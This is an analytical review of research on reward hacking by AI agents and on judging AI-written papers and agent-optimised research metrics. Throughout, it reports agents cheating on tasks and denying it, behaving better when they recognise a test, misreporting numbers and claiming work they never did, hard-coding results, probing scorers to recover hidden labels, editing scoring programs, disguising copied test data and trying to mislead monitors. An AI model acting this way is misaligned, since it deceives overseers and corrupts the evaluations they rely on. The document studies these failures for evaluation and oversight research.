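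Reward hacking rates from different tests are hard to compare. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Sonnet 4.5's successor, Sonnet 4.6, hacked in 69.4% of its BaitBench runs. This is little evidence that the newer model is worse, because the tasks and the definitions of hacking differ. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

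It is better to compare models' cheating rates on the same tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such a comparison on a benchmark still in development. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, at about 30%.

Part of this improvement may depend on whether the model treats a task as a test. In one environment, peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, low rates on recognisable tests will understate how often a model hacks in real research.

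peralice also looked at the runs that the automated grader had flagged. From Fable 5.2's explanations, these first seemed to be false alarms. The code showed otherwise: the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its program, and the differences materially changed what the solution did.

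## Studies of papers written by AI systems

Research agents now write complete papers. Some researchers judge these papers by having a language model score the text, while others compare the text with the code, data and logs that the agent left behind. Scoring takes minutes and works on any paper, but checking whether the agent did what its paper describes requires those records.

### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

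The AI Scientist, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, also describe an automated reviewer that scores the papers. It uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and works as follows:

1. A program extracts the paper's text from its PDF file.
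2. The model reads the text along with the reviewing guidelines of the NeurIPS conference. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores qualities such as soundness and presentation, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
3. The program repeats this until it has five independent reviews, all from the same model with the same instructions.
4. The model then takes the role of an area chair, the person at a conference who weighs up a paper's reviews. It reads the five reviews, looks for a consensus and makes the final decision.

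The prompt for the last step contains the reviews but not the paper, so the model is unlikely to correct an error that all five reviews share. The model receives no code or run logs at any step, and it never searches the literature.

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on human-written papers by comparing its decisions with those of the ICLR conference. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions the model might have seen during training. The other set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones. This measure averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so random guessing would give 50%. The drop is within the margin of error, so the model probably gained little from any memory of past decisions.

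In the two-committee NeurIPS experiment of 2021, which they used as a human benchmark, one committee's decisions predicted the other's with a balanced accuracy of 66%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs on par with people, but it makes different errors:

| | Share accepted among papers the conference accepted | Share accepted among papers the conference rejected |
|---|---|---|
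| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 45% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 52% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% |

For the 2025 papers, an acceptance by the automated reviewer multiplies the odds that the conference accepted the paper by 1.6 (83/52), while an acceptance by a second human committee multiplies them by 2.8. A rejection by the automated reviewer divides the odds by 2.8, and a rejection by the committee divides them by 1.6. The automated reviewer is therefore better at removing weak papers than at confirming good ones. The comparison is rough because the people and the model judged papers from different conferences.

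Much of this difference comes from the reviewer's threshold for accepting papers. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a preprint of the same work, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) told the model to reject papers if it was unsure. With this instruction, a single review wrongly accepted 18% of the rejected papers instead of 45%, but wrongly rejected 41% of the accepted ones instead of 15%. Balanced accuracy barely changed.

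The researchers also seem to have chosen their final design based on noisy scores. In a comparison of designs, balanced accuracy was 72% for one review, 66% for three combined and 77% for five combined. They chose the combination of five, which then scored 69% in the main test. The comparison's margin of error was about 11 points, so it is unclear how much combining reviews helps.

Four language models wrote 269 papers with a version of the AI Scientist that starts from code supplied by people. Average scores for each model and topic ranged from 1.1 for Llama 3.1 405B to 3.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest score was 5, or "borderline accept" on the NeurIPS scale. Papers by newer models scored higher, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that the system's research improves as models improve.

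A reviewer that sees only a paper's text cannot separate better research from better writing. It also cannot detect some false results. When the AI Scientist worked on small language models, a common failure was code that leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict. The resulting scores looked impressive, and a paper could report them accurately without revealing the leak.

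The researchers also submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. They chose the three from a larger number of drafts, 24 in one case, and did not edit them. The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. They judged that it met the workshop's standard, but that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

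The automated reviewer at first rejected all three papers. After the researchers adapted its instructions for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that human reviewers had accepted. Picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers' choice a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that the automated reviewer works on AI-written papers.

### Two other tests of model reviewers

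MLR-Bench compares a model judge with human reviewers on AI-written work. Chen and colleagues took 201 research tasks from conference workshops and had AI systems produce ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the results, and ten experienced conference reviewers assessed some of the same work. The model judge agreed with the reviewers about as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other, which is a modest achievement because two people often disagree about a paper.

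The judge gave the ideas about 8 out of 10 overall. On the ten tasks for which agents ran experiments, it gave the papers between 5.9 and 6.6. Every model that wrote papers scored about two points higher for clarity than for soundness, so the judge's scores did distinguish good writing from good results.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the experiments much higher than Gemini did, but averaging the two models' scores hid this difference. The agent that ran the experiments also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude may have given higher scores to its own work, or it may give higher scores in general. This part of the study included only one agent, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

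Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the 253 submissions from 1 to 6. The organisers had tuned the models' instructions on ICLR papers to bring their scores closer to people's. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

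The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Giving every paper 3.5, the middle of the scale, would have come closer to the human scores than Gemini did, because no score on the scale is more than 2.5 points from 3.5.

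Gemini might still have ranked the papers well, because adding the same number of points to every score does not change a correlation. But its reviews contained unearned praise. It called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had not finished the experiments or had shown only the good results.

The models were more useful for finding contradictions within a paper. One found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A separate program searched the web for every reference and found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the 253 submissions. Some of the unmatched references may exist, but the search gave the organisers evidence they could not have got from the papers alone.

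### Why agreement is not accuracy

High agreement between models may not mean that their scores are right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score 75 papers from 1 to 5. FARS, a commercial research agent, wrote 15 of them from its own proposals. Four other systems, including two versions of the AI Scientist, each wrote 15 from the same proposals. The scores from Gemini and Claude had a rank correlation of 0.907, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal conclude that this validates automated evaluation.

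The conclusion does not follow, because two models can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose that

score = quality + shared preference + individual noise

and that the three parts are unrelated. The shared preference might be for long papers or confident language. If quality accounts for 10% of the variance in the scores, the shared preference for 80% and noise for 10%, the two models' scores correlate at 0.9, but each model's scores correlate with quality at only 0.32 (√0.1). If quality instead accounts for 90% and there is no shared preference, the two models again correlate at 0.9, but each correlates with quality at 0.95. The correlation between the models is the same in both cases. Only an outside measure of quality, such as a retest of the results, can tell them apart. Shared preferences are a realistic worry, since language models make correlated errors and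 have accepted convincing papers about experiments that nobody ran.

Low agreement between models is more informative than high agreement. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with those of the other two models at only about 0.32. Two rankings that correlate this weakly cannot both correlate with the true ranking at more than about 0.81. Ravideshik and Kejriwal suggest that GPT-5.4 applied different criteria. This is plausible, but the agreement between the other two models does not show which criteria were better.

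Gemini's and Claude's scores each have a reported correlation of 0.961 with a combined score. This adds almost no information, because the combined score comes from the same reviews. Even if two models assigned scores at random, each model's scores would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of the two.

The high correlation may also reflect one easy distinction, between the FARS papers and the rest. Gemini and Claude both gave the FARS papers an average of 2.47, more than twice the average for any other system's papers. The other 60 papers therefore averaged less than 1.24, on a scale that starts at 1. If both models had given all 60 the lowest score and ranked the 15 FARS papers at random, their rank correlation would still have been about 0.98, even though they would have agreed only on which papers came from FARS.

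The distinction may be partly an artefact of how the AI Scientist papers were prepared. Both versions of the AI Scientist wrote three papers for each proposal, and a language model merged each set into one paper, which may well read worse than any of the three. The study is good evidence that Gemini and Claude both strongly prefer the FARS papers, but weak evidence that they can rank papers of similar quality.

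### Comparing papers with the agents' records

*Into the Unknown*, an October 2026 preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, US national laboratories and other institutions, examined the research behind AI-written papers. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or recent papers and listed conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. Most of the follow-ups are in physical and computational science, and about half are exploratory, with no single score to improve.

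Nine research agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. It had internet access, no time limit and, for problems that needed them, eight powerful GPUs. It had to submit its own paper, code and logs.

GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times against two lists of criteria. One list covered integrity, such as whether the reported numbers trace back to the logs and whether the described method matches the code. The other covered completeness and the scientist's conditions. A submission counted as meeting a criterion if it did so in at least three of the four judgements.

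No submission met every criterion, and 114 of the 135 had at least one integrity defect. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. A submission could have several of these defects. Outright cheating was rarer. Held-out data was used during development in 23 submissions, and two submissions presented hard-coded results as if the program had computed them.

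The integrity review is strict because a single failed criterion fails a submission. With about 18 criteria per submission, an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 15% of the time. However, most submissions were not close to passing, and 104 of the 135 would still fail if the review required only 90% of the criteria.

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including the older Claude Opus 5, never passed. According to this judge, newer models therefore did better than older ones from the same developer.

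GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers along with the others, so the high pass rate of its papers needs an independent check. *Beyond fabrication* used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 30 of the submissions again with the same criteria. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest, so Astra's preference for its own developer's models cannot explain the whole lead. Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

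Opus passed 7 of the 24 submissions that Astra had failed and failed one of the six that Astra had passed. If these rates held for all 135 submissions, Opus would find integrity defects in about 84 of them, compared with Astra's 114. This estimate is very rough because the 30 submissions that both models judged were not a simple random sample. The number depends on the judge, but both found defects in most of the submissions they examined.

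The *Into the Unknown* team also asked the scientists to assess three anonymous AI-written papers each. The judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had achieved the goal of the follow-up. But no submission had met all the scientists' conditions, so a judge that rejected everything might have agreed just as often. The scientists also made 133 criticisms of major weaknesses. The criteria covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with 83% of those covered. Coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64% on scientific quality and impact. One scientist accepted that a paper compared its method with earlier work but found that the comparison did not explain why the method took its form. The judge had missed this weakness.

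### When agents check their own work

Each agent could restart up to five times to review and improve its submission. The researchers read 64 run logs to see why this did not help more. In 58, the agent verified its work too leniently, either by treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or by accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but only reported it or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, the agent replaced the required work with something smaller without permission.

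Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the first program instead of the original plan, so it counted 41 of 41 runs as complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent relied on this check in later reviews.

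An auditor who reads only the report of such a check would make the same mistake. The audit has to start from the plan or the task description, since the agent's own list may already be incomplete. Every submission failed, so the study can't show whether agents that checked more strictly would have succeeded. Among submissions by the same agent, longer runs were no better than shorter ones, so more time alone did not seem to help.

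### Real numbers in the wrong place

When a paper's numbers contradict its logs, they are usually misattributed rather than invented. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings such as thresholds, and 53 of the results lacked support for what the paper claimed. The agent's files contained 47 of those 53, but they belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. The other six were missing from the files, but could have come from earlier literature or from a calculation that the agent never saved.

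For example, an agent might report the result of a single seed as the average over several seeds, or give the baseline's score as the new method's. Some mismatches were small, such as a claim of ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Others could make a useless change look like an improvement, whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone.

A program that accepts any number found anywhere in the files therefore misses most of these errors, and in two samples it accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. *Beyond fabrication* describes a better program, which also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching entry in the files. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered versions of the number, and certifies the original only if it matches well enough and better than every altered version. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had the right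 source.

However, the program certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were also correct. Treating an uncertified number as false would therefore usually be wrong. The program's approvals were more reliable when combined with a language model's. Of the 52 numbers that both the program and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted, 51 had the right source.

The program certified 76% of the results in GPT-6 Astra's papers but only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's, even though Opus 5.5 scored well in the integrity review. The review has only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers can be traced, so the judge may check mainly the headline results. *Beyond fabrication* treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has checked a large sample of Opus 5.5's numbers by hand.

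### How much code and logs help an auditor

In MLR-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that the coding agent produced invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases, often after a program had failed to run. The experiments covered ten tasks. If the figure means eight of the ten, the true rate could be between about 44% and 97%. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

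*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied failures on a larger scale. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent sees what earlier work had established and what it left unexplained, but not what the published paper found. Eight combinations of a language model and the software that runs it attempted every task, producing 800 run logs along with code, data and reports.

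Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. Three of them labelled 50 runs, refining the definitions over five rounds until they agreed closely. A language model auditor then labelled all 800 runs, so most of the collection's labels come from a model. All eight combinations showed the same patterns. Fei and colleagues trace them to a general failure to compare conclusions with findings and revise conclusions that the findings do not support. This fits the lenient self-checks in *Into the Unknown*.

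Access to the records also made auditing more accurate on the 50 runs labelled by people. A judge that read only the run's transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5% of the failure patterns the experts had marked, and 70.2% of the patterns it reported were correct. An auditor with the code, logs, data and report found 80.7% of the marked patterns, missing about half as many as the judge, and 85.4% of the patterns it reported were correct.

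Besides having access to the records, the auditor could run code, followed a detailed set of rules and had to cite evidence for every failure. A program also sent back analyses that were too thin. Some of the improvement may come from these features. But the transcript already contains much more than a finished paper, so a judge with only the paper might have done worse.

The experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, described earlier, also found large gains when an auditor had files from the research process or could read and run the code.

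Yamada and colleagues withheld logs from their automated reviewer to match the way people review papers, but they suggest adding them in future. An outside auditor could not check the logs of many systems, because most do not release their execution records. Ding and colleagues also looked for systems that run the whole research cycle without people and include an outside check on their results within it. They found only one, and it predates language model agents.

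### The two kinds of study side by side

| Study | Papers or runs | What the judge saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 269 AI-written papers | Paper | No score above 5 out of 10 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 253 papers with an AI first author | Paper | Average correlation of 0.48 between models |
| Ravideshik and Kejriwal | 75 AI-written papers | Paper | Correlations of 0.907 and about 0.32 |
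| Chen and colleagues | Experiments on 10 tasks | Output and execution log | Invented or invalid results in about 80% of cases |
| *Into the Unknown* | 135 submissions | Paper, code and logs | Integrity defects in 114 |
| Fei and colleagues | 800 runs | Report, code, data and logs | 45 patterns of failure |

Studies that score only the paper mostly find AI-written papers mediocre or poor, and studies that examine records find that many are also inaccurate. Readers cannot tell from a low score which results are false, so an audit is still needed. One paper by the AI Scientist satisfied workshop reviewers, but an independent evaluation cited in *Beyond fabrication* found that other manuscripts by the system contained invented numbers and conclusions that the experiments did not support.

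The scores are not comparable across studies. The scales end at 5, 6 and 10, so a 3 means something different on each, and the reviewers' instructions set different standards. The papers in Bianchi and colleagues' study also had human co-authors, many of whom contributed substantially.

MLR-Bench and *Into the Unknown* report similar failure rates (about 80% and 84%) but measure different things. MLR-Bench counted invented or invalid results from one 2025 model on machine learning tasks. *Into the Unknown* counted any integrity defect, including a small mismatch between paper and code, in work by nine newer agents on longer problems in other sciences. The similar rates are therefore not evidence that research agents have failed to improve.

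## Reports from agents that optimise a research metric

Many research agents receive a score after each experiment and keep whatever raises it, without ever writing a paper. The final score is then both the goal of the research and the main evidence that it worked. Several teams have described such runs in detail, including how the agents cheated and how well their best results held up under stricter tests.

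### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a team of Claude agents at Anthropic that worked on the open problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The problem is an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher labels which of two chat replies is better, and it is often wrong. A student that simply copies these labels also learns the teacher's mistakes. A good method gets the student to draw on what it already knows and do better than its teacher. The measure of success is

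performance gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method reaches 75%. The method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher. The division also magnifies noise: in this example, a lucky seed that adds one point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the score.

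Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, and the agents shared code and findings. When all the agents started without a direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

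The researchers could understand the agents' ideas, and checking an idea took them far less time than inventing one would have. One method, EM posterior, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own prediction. It corrects the labels using these estimates, trains the student on them, and repeats the estimate with the trained student's predictions. It scored 0.78.

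The comparison with people favours the agents because the two researchers had much less working time and tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many scores on the same test data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

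### Four hacks that nobody predicted

The agents had no access to the correct labels, and the researchers had removed patterns from the data that they thought an agent could exploit. The agents still found four kinds of hack:

- They exploited patterns in the data that had nothing to do with the teacher. On a mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- They trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
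- They worked out some of the hidden labels by changing individual predictions and watching the score.
- On a task that involved judging whether programs were correct, they ran the programs against tests, which made both teacher and student unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When the researchers patched the scoring system, the agents found new hacks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the team disqualified the hacked entries it detected.

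Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same hacks. A less precise score would probably be a better defence against guessing labels. Changing one prediction moves the score only slightly, so the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements, would usually repeat the old best score. The Ladder would not stop agents from exploiting patterns in the data, because this produces large gains on the test set, which it would report.

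### Stricter tests of the best ideas

The researchers next applied two of the agents' best ideas to mathematics and coding tasks not used in the search, allowing themselves to retune the settings but not change the methods. The best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is about twice the human baseline. The 0.94 is good evidence that repeated submissions don't explain most of the original gain. The second-best idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

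In the last test, at production scale, the team used EM posterior to train Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, on data about which replies people found helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's weak preferences on the production data. EM posterior can correct a label only if the model has a fairly clear preference between the two replies. They suspect the preferences were weak because the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, without reasoning first. This is plausible, but they have not tested other ways of asking.

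Anthropic calls the method in this trial, EM posterior, the agents' most effective one, but its score of 0.78 was well below the best score of 0.97. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether the best idea would work at production scale. It does show that a large gain on small models can become too small to measure at that scale.

The study also found a weakness in a common kind of retest. Each task had an additional test set with different material, such as competition problems for mathematics and harder problems for code. On these two tasks, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the additional set. One likely reason is that the researchers built the original and additional test sets in similar ways, so both contained the same patterns. Passing such a test shows that a gain carries over to the new set, but not that the method works for the stated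 reason. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend giving agents several kinds of data during the search and testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets afterwards.

### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) addressed some of these weaknesses. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

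The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions, so they could not work out individual labels from the score. The scoring program calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark. When the researchers ran the search with only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

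A language model monitor read each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent had to describe each method in writing before it saw any results, which stopped it from changing the explanation to fit the score.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each problem and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The chosen methods also reduced almost every type of unwanted behaviour in Petri, a program in which one model holds conversations with another and tries to provoke such behaviour. For the small models, Petri gives less biased evidence than the held-out benchmark, because the researchers didn't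 use Petri scores to choose the methods.

The check for lost abilities was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the model's score on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions lay entirely below the original model's. Given the number of questions, a model could lose about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods did some damage.

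### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The team implemented each idea and trained the model with three seeds. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

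The main limit of this comparison is that the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, for up to two days, while the human researchers could not. Feedback might have helped the humans a great deal, since on three of the seven problems none of their ideas both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is biased upwards. For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

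A fairer test in the same study compared 30 runs in which the agent started from a human idea with 30 in which it chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

The researchers also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is better than EM posterior's at production scale, but it comes from a different problem. The agent was also optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

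After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' logs for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged and confirmed cheating for 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a higher score. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. However, the reviewer was the same model as the agents, and the 2.4% excludes any cheating the log monitor missed.

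### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions. The agent gets one of four small base models, web access and ten hours on a GPU to raise the model's score as far as it can on one of seven benchmarks. It may choose any training method and collect its own data.

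The agent may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the scoring program or use a different model. A language model judge checks for violations by reading the run's code and training data. If it finds one, the run receives the untrained model's score. This removes any gain from detected cheating, but a false alarm also removes all of a legitimate gain. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations as well as raise false alarms.

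Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained as assistants. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a result of about 28% for the agents.

These gains partly reflect better formatting. One base model scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, because it often failed to answer in the required form. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1% without any training. Much of the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% could come from teaching the models to format their answers. In some narrow cases the gains went further. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. Google had trained its version for many tasks, and the agent only had to do well on one.

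In early trials, one agent edited the scoring program, and another submitted a ready-made assistant instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added the judge. When they later extended the leaderboard to more agents, their audit still found 23 cases of contaminated training data across five agents.

Some agents blatantly copied test questions into training data. MiniMax M2.5 loaded a science test into its training data, repeated it ten times, and noted in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 wrote test questions into data that it presented as synthetic, and in one case it renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. In less direct cases, agents studied which test questions a model got wrong and wrote training examples for those weaknesses, or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the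 test.

The records do not always show whether a violation was deliberate. The tool-use benchmark's public files include a section labelled "train" that holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. In another run, the same model wrote after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so. Rank and colleagues think that the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the model. A judge should reject the result in both cases, but the remedy for the first is to correct the label, while the remedy for the second is to repeat the rule during the run.

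Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the data support that claim only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3%, and its violations covered four benchmarks in 28 runs. If it had at least one on each, its violation rate was at least as high as Opus 4.6's 14%.

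The number of violations found also depends on how many runs are audited. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a later benchmark for training models that handle more than text, uses the same penalty and averages three runs. If a model scores 60% in each run and the untrained model scores 30%, flagging one run reduces that run's score to 30% and the average to 50%. But the reported audit covers only one of the three runs per benchmark, and unaudited runs keep their scores. If cheating were equally common in all three, the audit would miss about two thirds of it.

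### One set of instructions, two kinds of program

A smaller study shows how much an agent's result can depend on what it can see. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write a program for an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program reads an error-filled transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses and splits the text by verse. Its score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that recognises nothing scores 2.0. Each agent made three attempts.

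Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, where lower is better, but Codex's tenfold lead was misleading. Both agents had invented the same general method, and their scores were fairly close after 13 experiments, by which point Claude Code's runs had stopped. Codex continued and wrote special cases for individual recordings. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. The instructions didn't prohibit this. The agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with, and the scoring program printed the correct answer after each failure.

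Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers, which had an error of about 0.008 because two of them were inconsistent. This was a useful warning sign, because a program that beats the official answers has either corrected mistakes in them or been fitted to them.

For a second round, the researchers held out 107 of the 258 recordings, stopped printing the correct answers, told the agents about the held-out data, and isolated each run from the others. The isolation was necessary because one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution in a shared code history. The fixed verse numbers disappeared, but nobody can tell which of the four changes was responsible.

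The researchers had expected Codex's programs to do worse on new recordings, but the programs were better than Claude Code's at identifying and splitting verses, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121, and were more consistent. Codex's extra tuning neither helped nor hurt on new data. Codex did worse on the full score (0.251 compared with 0.121) because one of its programs treated a recording that contained no recitation as recitation. The held-out data had only two such recordings, so the mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. With three runs per agent, Askarbekuly and colleagues make no claim about lasting differences between the two products.

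The app now uses the best program from the study. This program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the one people had built over several months. Nobody had designed the old program for this score. The team also chose the new program partly by its held-out result, but that selection is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### When the score is the wrong target

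Held-out data cannot help if the score measures the wrong thing. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments in which agents worked on Amazon's book recommendations. One of their systems sorts millions of books into clusters, then divides these into smaller clusters. Its main score measures how similar the books within a cluster are:

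coherence = 0.5 · L1 + 0.3 · L2 + 0.2 · L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities at the three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise the score by allowing more clusters, since small clusters contain more similar books. At the deeper levels, many clusters ended up with a single book, which is useless for someone browsing.

The agent could not edit the scoring program, which prevents tampering, but the program correctly calculated a score that no longer reflected what people wanted. The researchers had to notice the problem themselves, limit the agent's choices and add measures of whether the clusters were usable. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no version met all the targets for coherence, genre and cluster size. The agent kept optimising and never questioned whether the score was right or the targets were achievable, which Chandran and colleagues call "metric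 fixation". People eventually concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a separate processing step to deal with the conflict.

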